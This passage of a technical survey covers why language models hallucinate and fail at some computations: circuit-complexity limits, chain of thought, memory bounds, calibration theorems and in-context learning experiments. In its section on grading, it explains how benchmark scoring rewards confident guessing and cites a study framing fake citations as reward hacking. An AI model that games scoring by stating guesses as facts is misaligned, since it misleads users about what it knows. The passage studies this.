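error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

If the best judge in the family misclassifies 10% of pairs, every model in the family answers at least 15% of four-option questions incorrectly. A judge that rejects every pair is wrong half the time, so the best judge's error rate, opt, is at most one half. When opt is one half, the bound equals 1 − 1/C, the error rate of random guessing among C options.

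The trigram model described earlier reaches this worst case. If its "She" and "He" prompts are equally frequent and the options are "her mind" and "his mind", the judging task has four equally likely prompt-option pairs, two valid and two invalid. The model gives each option the same probability after both prompts, so any threshold either accepts the option after both or rejects it after both, and one of the two decisions is wrong. Thus opt is one half, and with C = 2 the error rate is at least 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, even though each prompt contains the pronoun that determines the answer.

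This kind of failure can also produce confident errors. Suppose that nine in ten prompts begin with "She" and the rest with "He". The trigram model cannot distinguish the two, so the best-fitting version gives "her mind" a probability of 0.9 after either prompt. If it always outputs the more probable option, it is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. But it gets every "He" prompt wrong with the same 90% confidence.

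The theorem is harder to use for a large transformer, because finding opt would mean searching every possible setting of the weights. The TC0 result does not give opt either, because a family may fail on some inputs of every large size and still be right on nearly all the inputs that people use.

### Steps written into the context

All these limits apply to a single pass, but a language model makes one pass for every token it generates. If it writes "John's mother is Helen" before answering, the next pass starts with Helen's name in the prompt and needs just one more lookup. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. Chen and colleagues prove that a small one-layer transformer can compose *L* functions by writing *L* steps, whereas the size of an *L*-layer transformer without those steps must grow polynomially with the length of the prompt.

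The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. For example, one problem is to find where each of five cups ends up after a list of *n* shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) discusses the mathematical form of this problem, which theorists widely believe to lie outside TC0. A transformer can solve it in a number of steps proportional to *n* by writing down the arrangement after each shuffle. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal work out what chains of different lengths add. The table combines their results with others that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, for networks with about log *n* bits of precision.

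| Steps written for an input of length *n* | What the network can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Cup shuffling and similar step-by-step tracking, but nothing that needs more than about *n*² time |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

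The rows for linear and polynomial chains assume a simplified form of attention that averages only the highest-scoring tokens. The second row matters in practice because log *n* is only about 10 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so a few remarks before the answer may add little to what the model can compute.

One long chain of reasoning can solve a task that many short chains cannot. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model is given a graph made of two disconnected pieces and must decide which of two target points lies in the same piece as a starting point. Chance accuracy is 50%. The paper proves that, if TC0 does not contain all of L, one sufficiently long chain solves the task, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length stays close to 50% on large graphs. Voting doesn't help because a constant-depth circuit can also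 count the votes, so the whole procedure remains in TC0.

Mirtaheri and colleagues get more precise numbers from a simplified model in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point. If the two pieces are paths of 20 links, 19 steps always suffice, but an algorithm that takes nine or fewer is right exactly half the time. Real chains of thought need not work this way, so they also ran experiments on harder networks with branches and dead ends. They tested open reasoning models, including a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and small transformers trained on the task. Over part of the range, when chains were slightly shorter, far more of them were needed to reach the same accuracy.

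Written steps showed the same benefit in a less formal case, when DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK and DeepSeek-R1 avoided the error by spelling out the word. The prompt included the instruction "just say the number with no commentary", so V3 had no room for written steps. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is the better model for this task, assuming the two had similar training data. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the written steps, because R1 also had further training in reasoning. V3's failure does not illustrate the TC0 limit either, because a network of its size could in principle give the right number in one pass. It could convert the few tokens into letters with a fixed table and count the Ds with threshold gates, which are well suited to counting.

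### Evidence, working, procedures and tool output

Extra text in a prompt can therefore help for different reasons. If the list of mothers omits Helen's, a document that names her mother supplies evidence that no reasoning about the list could recover. If the list is complete, the sentence "John's mother is Helen" only writes out an intermediate step. It follows from what the prompt already contains, so it would be useless to the ideal Bayesian learner, but it saves a real network a step that it may be unable to fit into one pass.

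*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* cites two observations that suggest chains of thought do more than supply information. Models improve when the prompt merely tells them to think step by step, and they can improve even when the worked examples in the prompt contain incorrect reasoning. Written steps can also do harm, because a wrong intermediate result becomes part of the prompt for later passes. Peng and colleagues describe how one wrong token can lead to a series of errors.

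A prompt can also contain a procedure, such as "find the mother, then find her mother". Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that correctly executes any TC0 circuit described in its prompt. One set of weights can therefore carry out many rules, including rules that no training example followed, if the prompt spells them out. But the description does not add layers, so if a procedure needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows, the model still has to write them out.

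Finally, the prompt may contain the output of a tool, for example the result of a database query for John's grandmother. The model can read and repeat this output as it would other evidence, but another program has done the computation. A correct answer shows that the combined system works, while the model on its own may still be unable to perform the operation. Searching for documents replaces this computation only if one of them contains the result, so Kalai and colleagues warn that search may not correct miscalculations like the letter count.

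A model may fail at cup shuffling when it must answer at once but succeed, with the same weights and information, when it can write 500 tokens first. Any claim that a model cannot carry out an operation should therefore state how much the model was allowed to write and whether it had tools.

### How far the proofs reach

Most of these theorems concern the worst case and inputs above some size, which is often unknown. A problem outside TC0 can still be easy at the lengths people use. Peng and colleagues call complexity results of this kind "mere warnings" and recall an early proof that transformers cannot determine whether a phrase contains an even number of negations. Other researchers later found transformers that did this reliably at every practical length.

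The bounds can also overestimate what the network can do. The proof about grandmothers lets Grace compress her list in the best possible way, whereas a real attention head can send only a weighted average, so failures may begin at much smaller sizes than the formula gives. Peng and colleagues report that language models gave wrong answers to short composition prompts, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal, and the models date from early 2024 or before.

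The results of Peng and colleagues do not explain why transformers perform poorly on multi-digit multiplication in one pass. The paper connects the two by treating multiplication as an example of evaluating a circuit, but the hard problem is to evaluate any circuit that the prompt describes. Multiplication is one fixed problem, and a standard result in circuit complexity places it inside TC0.

One possible explanation is that training never found the right weights. The positive results in the table don't rule this out. They prove that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them by hand, but not that training on text would produce them. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating such results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field. A proof that a network cannot compute a function does apply to trained models, because it covers every setting of the weights.

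## How many facts a model can store, and why the overflow comes out as confident answers

The proofs about circuits and layers concern answers that a model could work out from the prompt. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday, so it must have stored the date, and a finite set of weights has room for only so many such facts. Proofs about storage show how many errors this limit forces. They also help explain why a model that lacks a fact so often gives a specific false answer instead of a vague one or none, which limited storage alone does not explain.

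### What a memory of 160 bits can hold

Wang and colleagues study a test with *N* questions, each with *K* possible answers. The correct answers are random and independent, so none gives a clue to another. The learner sees the answers to *M* of the questions and keeps *B* bits of information about them. It must then answer a random question from the full set without looking anything up.

With *K* = 10 and *B* = 160, as in the earlier example, a learner that has seen 500 answers can keep about 48 of them exactly and forget the rest, or keep a rough record of all 500. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives the lowest error rate that a rough record can have.

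Picture the *M* answers as a completed answer sheet. There are K^M possible sheets. Before seeing any answers, the learner prepares a catalogue of 2^B sheets, and afterwards its memory holds only the catalogue number of the sheet closest to the truth. If the learner tolerates errors in a fraction *D* of the entries, one catalogue sheet can stand for about

2^(M × [h(D) + D log₂(K − 1)])

possible true sheets. The term h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) accounts for which entries are wrong, and log₂(K − 1) accounts for the wrong answer in each. Dividing K^M by this number gives the size of catalogue that the learner needs. The logarithm of that size, divided by *M*, is the memory needed per fact:

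R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

This is the rate-distortion function. It equals log₂ K, the cost of exact storage, when *D* is zero, and it falls to zero when *D* reaches 1 − 1/K, the error rate of pure guessing. Read in the other direction, it gives δ(r), the lowest error rate possible with *r* bits per fact. The theorem is

error ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

A memory of *B* bits carries at most *B* bits of information about the seen answers, so the learner's reconstruction of them can carry no more than that. A reconstruction with error rate *D* needs at least M × R(D) bits, so *D* cannot be lower than δ(B/M). The memory carries no information about the unseen answers, so any guess at one of them is right with probability 1/K. A random question is one of the seen ones with probability M/N, and averaging the two cases proves the bound.

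The left-hand term is the error from imprecise storage, and the right-hand term is the error from missing training coverage. Wang and colleagues computed the bound for 5,000 questions, ten answers and 160 bits:

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts | Error on all 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 0.011 | 0.891 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.275 | 0.888 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.653 | 0.875 |
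| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.787 | 0.855 |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

As the learner sees more facts, it gets more of them wrong, but its error on the whole test falls. A learner that stored 48 answers exactly and guessed the rest would get about 543 questions right. One that spread the same 160 bits over all 5,000 facts could get about 845 right. When a test counts only correct answers, a learner can therefore score higher by storing a little about every fact than by storing a few facts exactly.

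As with pure guessing, these errors need not be confident, since a learner that gets 65% of the seen facts wrong can report 35% confidence in each answer. Pretraining minimizes log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, rather than directly rewarding correct answers. For 500 facts and 160 bits, the total log loss cannot fall below about 1,660 − 160 = 1,500 bits, however the learner uses its memory. Storing 48 answers exactly and giving each option 10% on the other 452 questions reaches that minimum with no confident errors, but only if the learner can tell which 48 answers it has stored.

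### The cost of a list of known facts

The theorem doesn't count the memory the learner needs to record which questions it has seen. Wang and colleagues call this convention free addressing and chose it because it favours the learner. Without it, the learner would also have to store a list of the 500 questions it saw out of 5,000. That list takes about 2,340 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the binomial coefficient C(5000, 500), which is more than the 1,660 or so bits needed for the 500 answers. With only 160 bits in total, the learner could store about 12 facts and the list identifying them, compared with 48 facts when the list isn't counted.

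The learner can save this memory by doing without a list. Suppose every sheet in the catalogue has random entries for all 5,000 questions. If the sheet numbers are a little over 1,660 bits long, the catalogue is large enough to contain a sheet that matches all 500 seen answers, and the learner can answer those questions correctly by storing only that sheet's number. The sheet also has entries for the other 4,500 questions, but nine in ten of those are wrong, and nothing in the memory distinguishes the wrong entries from the correct ones.

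If training includes only seen questions, it rewards full confidence in the sheet, because every entry checked during training is correct. The learner will then be just as confident on the 4,500 questions outside its training coverage.

Wang and colleagues also give a version of their bound for a learner that must keep an exact list, which subtracts the memory used by the list from the memory available for answers. With 500 facts and 160 bits, nothing is left for answers and the learner can only guess. The catalogue of full sheets shows that a learner that only has to answer can skip the list and, for large numbers of facts, still approach the original bound. Storing the list lets a learner recognize an unseen question and decline to answer it.

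### Why an economical list accepts some falsehoods

A Bloom filter is a kind of approximate list that programmers have used since 1970. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, the program computes several positions from the item and sets the bits there to 1. To check whether an item is stored, it computes the item's positions the same way and accepts the item if all the bits there are 1. The filter accepts every stored item. It rejects most other items, but it accepts one by mistake when stored items happen to have set all the bits at that item's positions.

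When the stored items are a tiny fraction of all possible items, such a filter needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per item, where ε is the share of other items it wrongly accepts. An error rate of 1% requires about 6.6 bits per item. An exact list needs much more memory, about 31 bits per number to pick out 10,000 of all 13-digit numbers.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat a language model as a filter of this kind. The items are plausible statements, and the stored items are the facts in the training data. The model gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the statement is a fact, rather than accepting or rejecting it. Every statement outside the training data counts as false, which makes the task easier because the model only has to recognize the facts it was trained on.

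The theorem applies when facts are rare among plausible statements and follow no pattern. The memory needed per fact, in bits, is then the smallest possible Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of scores on facts and on non-facts. The same measure determined where a misspecified posterior settles. Here it measures how much the scores of facts must differ from those an arbitrary statement would get.

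With log loss as the measure of error, the cheapest pair of distributions has an unexpected shape. All facts get the same high score, *x*. Most non-facts get 0, but a share *q* of them gets exactly *x*, and

memory per fact = log₂(1/q)

No statement gets an intermediate score. If the model gave some non-facts a score that no fact has, that score would identify them as non-facts, so the model could lower it to 0 without using more memory. The remaining non-facts are indistinguishable from facts in the model's memory, so they must have the same score as the facts. No threshold on the score can therefore remove these non-facts and keep the facts.

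Suppose the model has 5 bits for each fact, so *q* is 1/32. If facts and non-facts appear equally often in training, the best shared score is 1/(1 + *q*), or about 0.97, and this score is perfectly calibrated on that mixture. But if there are 1,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact, the model accepts about 31 falsehoods for each fact, and only 3% of the statements it scores at 0.97 are true.

The result depends on log loss, which grows without limit as a fact's score approaches zero. Guo and Li also analyse plain accept-or-reject decisions, in which the penalty for forgetting a fact is limited. For the same 5 bits per fact, their formula allows a filter that forgets half of the facts and wrongly accepts only about one non-fact in 4,000. With 1,000 falsehoods for every fact, about two thirds of the statements it accepts would be true. A developer who cares more about false statements than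 about forgotten facts could do far better than the log-loss optimum, although the model would also refuse many questions it might have answered. A filter with finite memory cannot bring false acceptances down to zero as the number of plausible statements grows without limit, unless it rejects everything.

Memory for arbitrary facts is scarce even in a network with billions of weights. Guo and Li attribute this to competition with grammar, reasoning and other regularities, which take precedence because they lower the training loss more. Common training methods also discourage pure memorization.

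Guo and Li tested whether a trained network behaves like the ideal filter by training small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Most other strings scored near zero, but some scored as high as the stored strings. The scores required about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates. When training put too little weight on the stored strings, the scores of both stored and other strings spread out, which the theorem does not predict. The experiment supports the overlap between the scores of facts and falsehoods more strongly than it supports the exact two-point shape.

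### Birthdays that the training text gives only once

The filter theorem assumes that the model has complete data but too little memory, whereas Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider incomplete data and put no limit on memory. They study arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They prove that a calibrated model makes false claims of this kind at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

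That share comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If a fifth of the examples in a large sample appear only once, the chance that the next example will be new is also about a fifth.

Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem in 2025 to cover questions and the reply "I don't know". Let *N* now be the number of training examples, and let the singleton rate be the number of questions that training answers exactly once, divided by *N*. With at least 99% probability,

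error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has and δ now measures miscalibration at one threshold. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday it gives only once. The singleton rate is 0.20. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore give a wrong date to at least 18% of birthday questions from the same source. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90 and the bound would be empty.

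The model may remember those 20 million people's birthdays perfectly and still make errors about other people. The 20 million figure indicates how many questions will be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A calibrated model answers such questions with a date about as often as the source text would, but it cannot tell which date is right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

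Pretraining tends to produce the calibration that the theorem requires. If a model put too much probability on the answers above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would reduce its training loss, so further training should correct the excess. Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies mainly to base models, which have had only pretraining. A program with a table of known answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

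Giving up calibration alone is not enough to prevent false statements. *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) uses the framework of Kalai and Vempala to study how likely a model is to innovate, meaning to produce statements outside its training data. In that framework, a false statement is always an innovation because the training data contain only truths. Conversely, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also state falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data cannot prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

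These results assume that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and that true statements are rare among plausible ones. This strong assumption excludes facts that the text repeats and anything a model could work out, such as a sum it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala note that most research papers appear many times in training data, through reference lists, their authors' websites and databases, so missing data do not explain why models invent citations. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which the theorems on memory address.

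In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship with 20,000 film facts from the IMDb database, each a sequence of actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often individual facts repeated, drew 5,000 training examples and trained a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. The share of false sequences among its outputs rose with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then gave some training examples extra weight without changing that share, which made the model less calibrated and reduced its falsehoods, as the theorem allows. They suggest that developers reconsider the common practice of removing nearly all duplicates from training text.

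Some of a bigram model's false films have a more basic cause: the model can't connect distant items, which also explains the trigram model's mistake with "her mind". After an actor's name, it may continue with a co-star from one film, and after the co-star's name with the title of another. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer memories made fewer such errors but showed the same overall relationship, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

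### Grading that rewards guesses

Training after pretraining could teach a model to decline more often, but would make it less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage declining. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* points from answering and none from declining, so even guessing a birthday at random, with *p* = 1/365, has a higher expected score than declining.

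Nine of the ten popular tests examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still score a fair answer containing falsehoods higher. Developers use such scores to choose among training data, methods and finished models, so the scores can make a model more likely to guess even if nobody trains it directly on the tests. Search helps only when it finds the answer, and when it finds nothing, the scoring still favours a guess.

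A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

The expected score from answering is positive only if *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). To reward answering only above a chosen threshold *t*, the examiner sets the penalty L to t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.2 and should decline. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1 and 9 points.

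The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a false claim about the weight limit of a lift is worse than a wrongly expanded acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, a format they call an open rubric. The same model can then guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

In the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA test. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, it improved the score at every penalty. When there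 was no penalty, the model had no reason to decline, so it picked the better of its two answers.

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of a model's answers were right, although the models were instructed to answer only when their confidence was above that level. The team used default settings and did not equalize costs, and developers have since released newer models. The result is therefore better evidence of a common weakness in early 2026 than of how the models rank or how well any of them performs now.

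The experiment does not show how much of the guessing comes from the scoring of earlier tests. A model might also guess because, like Guo and Li's filter, it gives some falsehoods the same score as facts and cannot detect when it should decline. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly criticizes Kalai and colleagues for naming both the missing fact and the incentive to answer without separating them empirically. That paper compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve almost nothing in either case, but only for the unanswerable questions is every specific answer wrong.

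The two explanations call for different remedies. Better scoring can teach a model to act on uncertainty it already registers. But if the memory has no trace of whether a fact was in the training data, a new scoring rule can only make the model decline more often overall, including on facts it has stored.

### Shared structure and unequal questions

The main objection to all these bounds is that real facts are not random. Wang and colleagues extend their theorem to a simple kind of structure, in which one stored fact determines the answers to *c* questions through known rules. For example, a person's birthday determines how many days into the year it falls. With 160 bits and 250 unrelated facts, the lowest possible error on the 5,000 questions is 0.882. If each of those facts answers ten questions, the lowest possible error falls to 0.716. The error on each stored fact is 0.531 in both cases,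 but the stored facts now cover half of the test instead of a twentieth. The model must also be able to apply the rule, which for birthdays means counting the days.

To reduce the memory a model needs, structure in the facts must also help it tell true from false. Besides testing random numbers, Guo and Li fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, to recognize 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. ISBNs have regular prefixes for publishers, yet the memory needed was in the same range above the theoretical minimum as for the random numbers. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes too, so knowing the prefixes did not help the model separate real from false. The same may be true of fluent falsehoods in general, since a made-up birthday is still a valid date and a made-up citation still has a plausible title.

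People also ask some questions more often than others. The theorem of Wang and colleagues averages over a set of equally likely questions, and 48 stored facts answer less than 1% of them. If a few hundred famous people account for most birthday questions, a model with a small memory that holds those birthdays will answer most of the questions correctly. The memory limit then causes errors mainly on obscure subjects. Missing training coverage also has its largest effect there, so ordinary test scores cannot easily separate the two causes.

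Wang and colleagues define *B* as effective memory, the information that a model devotes to the facts in question. Researchers can't determine *B* from the number of weights either, because architecture, training and competition from other material all influence it. To test whether a model forgot a fact for lack of room, they have to control how many unrelated facts it saw and vary its capacity separately.

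## Experiments on models whose training data is fully known

The proofs depend on properties that nobody can determine for a commercial language model, such as which rules its training data contained or how much of its memory is taken up by unrelated facts. Researchers can control both by training a small model on data generated by a program, or by teaching invented facts to a larger one. They then know in advance whether a question lies inside training coverage, and can check whether errors appear where the theory predicts.

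### Transformers that learn functions instead of text

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced the method behind most of the experiments on rules. They trained a transformer on numbers instead of text. Each training prompt listed inputs to one function, each followed by its output, and the model had to predict every output from its input and the pairs before it. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and a linear function multiplied each number by a coefficient and added up the products. Every prompt used new random coefficients, so the model had to infer the function from the examples.

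Twenty noiseless examples determine 20 coefficients exactly, so least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions, makes no error after 20 examples. The transformer, with 9.5 million parameters, had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

Memorization cannot explain this result. The training data contained 32 million lists of coefficients, and choosing the best match among them for each new prompt would give an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a model on only 10,000 lists. It did about as well as the original, although the best match among those lists would give an error of about 0.5. The model had learned a procedure that works for linear functions in general.

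The procedure still only approximated least squares, which is equally accurate for inputs of any size. The procedure's error hardly grew when the final input was up to twice its usual size, but it rose slowly beyond that. The method also worked for other classes of functions, including decision trees and small neural networks, when the team trained a model on each.

### A quadratic rule for a model trained on linear ones

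Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the storage theorem, tested how transformers handle examples that follow a rule from a class left out of training. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, they trained three models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model: one on linear functions, one on quadratic functions (which square each input number before applying the coefficients), and one on small neural networks. They then tested every model on all three classes. For comparison, they also fitted an ordinary function from each class directly to the examples in the prompt.

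Each model's error fell almost to zero on the class of functions it was trained on. On another class, a longer prompt brought the error close to that of an ordinary fit using functions from the training class. The model trained on linear functions therefore ended up about as wrong about a quadratic rule as a linear fit is. The inputs were symmetric around zero, so the best linear fit to a sum of squares is flat, like the best straight line for y = x² in the earlier example, and explains none of the variation.

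On unfamiliar classes, the error of the models trained on linear and quadratic functions peaked when the prompt contained exactly 20 examples. Least squares has the same peak. With 20 coefficients and 20 examples, one set of coefficients reproduces every example, including the part of the data that the fitted class cannot explain, and those coefficients can be enormous. Further examples bring them back to reasonable values. The shared peak is stronger evidence that the model was fitting a linear function than high error alone, because a general failure on unusual prompts would not be expected to produce the highest error at 20 examples.

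Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on several classes tended to apply whichever class gave the lowest error on the new task. The theory of misspecified learning roughly predicts this, since a posterior that excludes the true rule concentrates on the closest one available.

The transformer trained on quadratic functions learned them well, and it differs from the model that failed on them only in its training data, so the failure is not a limit of the architecture. Training on more diverse linear functions did not help the model generalize beyond that class.

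### A wrong answer with the right label in the prompt

Language models can sort film reviews into "foo" and "bar" after a few examples, though these labels are meaningless and probably never appeared in this role in training. Some researchers take this as evidence that a prompt can teach a model a new task. Wang and colleagues built an artificial version to find out what the ability depends on.

In their version, a linear function gives every input a score, and inputs with similar scores share a label. The labels are arbitrary and change from prompt to prompt. To answer, the model has to estimate the new input's score, find an earlier example with a similar score and copy its label. With about 50 examples, the prompt very likely contains the right label.

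Of three models trained on this task with different ranges of labels, only the one with the widest range could handle labels absent from its training data, so the ability to copy an unfamiliar label seems to come from training on many labels. The team then replaced the linear scoring function with a quadratic one. All three models failed, and the wider range of labels gave no advantage. The right label was still available to copy, but the models could not identify which example to copy it from.

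This is close to a pure capability gap. The label was already in the prompt, so a search system could not have helped by finding it. The model lacked the rule that connects the new input to the right example.

The team also tested a pretrained language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B. They created a random linear rule that assigned each word to one of ten label words using its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Llama's accuracy stayed close to the 10% chance level. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten word–label pairs 20 times, so that it could copy the answer. A GPT-2 model trained on the random rule learned it, which suggests that the task is not too hard for a transformer.

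In a more natural test, the examples paired each word with its antonym or French translation, spelled backwards. Llama reversed the original word more often than it gave the correct answer. Wang and colleagues argue that reversing a given word is the more common task, so the model used the more familiar rule that partly fitted the examples.

Both tests scored the direct answers of an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024. A model that first wrote down the French word and then reversed it would need only familiar steps. The results for the small transformers are stronger evidence about missing rules, because the experimenters knew exactly which functions the training had included.

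### Linear tasks that training left out

The ideal Bayesian predictor also fails on any linear function with zero prior weight, so the same theory predicts errors even within the linear class. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* and found that transformers can do much better than the theory predicts.

They used linear functions with ten coefficients, which can be pictured as an arrow in ten-dimensional space. They gave all the arrows the same length, so that tasks differed only in direction. They then chose one reference direction and trained twelve models, each only on tasks within a certain angle of it. The limits ranged from 15° to 180°, which includes every possible task. Finally, they measured the error for directions at every angle from the reference, with 50 examples per prompt.

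Models with a limit below about 120° worked well on tasks inside their training range but were less accurate outside it. With a limit of about 120° or more, the error was low for all directions, including those almost opposite to the reference. When the team added noise with a variance of 0.25 to the outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°.

The optimal Bayesian predictor for the same training data could not have generalized this way. It can only choose among directions inside the training range, so with a limit of 120°, its best choice for a task at 175° is 55° away from the truth. Even with unlimited examples, its squared error would be 2 − 2 cos 55°, or about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. Goddard and colleagues point out that the transformers generalized because they failed to fit the optimal solution to their training distribution. Their models with wide training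 ranges behaved much like least squares, which favors no direction.

With few examples in the prompt, the models trained on narrow ranges were more accurate than least squares inside their range, because they could exclude most directions in advance. This specialization made them less accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

In ten dimensions, most directions lie near a right angle to any given one, so a limit of 120° covers about 94% of all directions, and a limit of 135° covers more than 99%. Full generalization therefore required nearly complete coverage. However, models with a limit of 45°, which covers less than 1% of directions, still did better outside their training range than the Bayesian predictor.

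In another 480 models, the team varied both the angle and the number of distinct training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even within the training range. Others generalized within that range but not beyond it. Only models trained with both many tasks and a wide angle generalized across the whole space.

Transformers trained on linear functions can solve unseen linear tasks but not quadratic ones. Even if the training tasks cover only a narrow range of directions, that range contains ten coefficient vectors whose weighted sums produce all the others. Least squares also works the same way for any coefficients, so a model that approximates it can solve linear tasks absent from its training data. But no weighted sum of linear functions is quadratic, and fitting a linear function to the original inputs cannot reproduce a curve.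 The procedure a model learns therefore determines which tasks it can solve, and these can extend well beyond the tasks in its training data.

Goddard and colleagues observed similar transitions in nonlinear regression, so the effect is not limited to linear functions. But the results cannot be used to predict how far a procedure will extend in a model trained on ordinary text, because nobody can measure the angle between a new task and that model's training tasks.

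### Distant questions that the training data already answer

A model that cannot extend a rule might still recognize where its answers stop being reliable. *Exactness at Inference* tests this possibility with ordinary neural networks, not language models, and one function called a radial chirp:

f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²)

The value depends only on the distance *r* from the origin, and it goes up and down faster as *r* increases. The training set contained 1,200 points with *r* between 1 and 2.2, and the distant test queries had *r* between 2.2 and 4.

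Let *u* = x² + y² = r². The function repeats whenever *u* increases by 2π, or about 6.28. The training points cover values of *u* from 1 to 4.84. A query at r = 3 has *u* = 9, and subtracting one period gives 2.72, which is inside the training range, so anyone who knows that the function repeats can find the answer in the training data. A query at r = 2.5 is closer to the training points, but adding or subtracting periods never brings its *u* of 6.25 into the training range.

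The distant queries cover values of *u* from 4.84 to 16. Two parts of this interval match the training range, from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16. Together they make up 56.2% of the interval, and 56.3% of the distant queries in the actual sample were determined in this way. The determined queries form rings that alternate with rings of undetermined ones, so distance from the training data is not enough to tell whether a query is determined.

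The experiment then applied two common ways of detecting unreliable predictions. One used disagreement among an ensemble of six networks to measure uncertainty. The other used the distance to the nearest training point.

| | Determined queries | Undetermined queries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distant queries | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Error of the ensemble | 4.43 | 4.21 |
| Disagreement divided by error | 0.23 | 0.24 |
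| Average distance to the nearest training point | 1.16 | 0.82 |

The ensemble was equally wrong on both kinds. The true values lie between −1 and 1, so errors this large mean many predictions fell far outside the possible range. Yet the networks differed from each other by only about a quarter of their error. As with the straight-line learners described earlier, disagreement does not reveal an error that all members share.

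Both signals also ranked the two kinds of query in the wrong order. In a random pair of one determined and one undetermined query, the determined query was farther from the training data 69% of the time and caused more disagreement 67% of the time. A system that declined to answer whenever either signal was high would therefore reject determined queries more often than undetermined ones.

Training error was no better at predicting error far from the training data. A network built from sine waves, which suit this function, reached a training loss 6 to more than 100 times lower than a standard network's. Its error at distant points was still between 1.10 and 1.31, worse than always answering zero, and the version that fit the training data best was among the worst at those points.

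By contrast, a program that searched through formulas recovered sin(x² + y²) itself. Its error on the determined queries was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, about the computer's rounding error. The training data alone was also strong evidence that the formula was right, because the best genuinely different formula had a squared error around thirty orders of magnitude larger.

### What a model can certify about its own answers

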